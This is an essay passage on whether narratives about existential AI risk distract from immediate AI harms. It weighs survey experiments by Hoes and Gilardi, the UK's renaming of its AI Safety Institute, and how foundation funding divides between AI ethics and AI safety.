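In a June 2023 editorial, *Nature* argued that talk of AI doomsday lets company executives dominate the debate about regulation while people already harmed by AI go unheard.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the part of this argument that concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, people worried much more about immediate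 harms than about catastrophe.

The sample is large, and Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, so their study is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument. But it covers only how people react shortly after reading a few headlines. Years of coverage might have a different effect, and the officials and donors whom Gebru has in mind might react differently.

Hoes and Gilardi's study also can't settle the question about money, because a person can become more worried about one danger without becoming less worried about another, but can't spend the same dollar twice. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten drew a similar distinction in an argument about whether fear of superintelligence displaces concern about present AI. The reader said that students talking late at night can worry about everything, but the United States Senate has so little time for debate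 that an hour spent on one bill is an hour lost to another. A foundation with a fixed budget is more like the Senate than like the students or the study's participants.

When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks and would not focus on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias or discrimination. Critics can fairly cite this as a case where a public body dropped work on a present harm. But the government put more emphasis on national security and crime, including fraud and child sexual abuse, than on superintelligence, and those are present harms too.

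At research conferences, papers on AI ethics roughly kept their share while papers on safety multiplied. The two kinds of work also get their money largely from different donors. Gebru's institute started in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations such as MacArthur and Ford, which aren't among the main funders of AI risk work. In October 2025 MacArthur, the Omidyar Network and several other foundations promised $500 million over five years to make AI serve people better, in a programme called Humanity AI. Its $100 million a year is about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. People who work on present harms have reason to resent the gap, but it doesn't show that they lost money to safety research. To show that, they would need to find donors who left their cause for safety.
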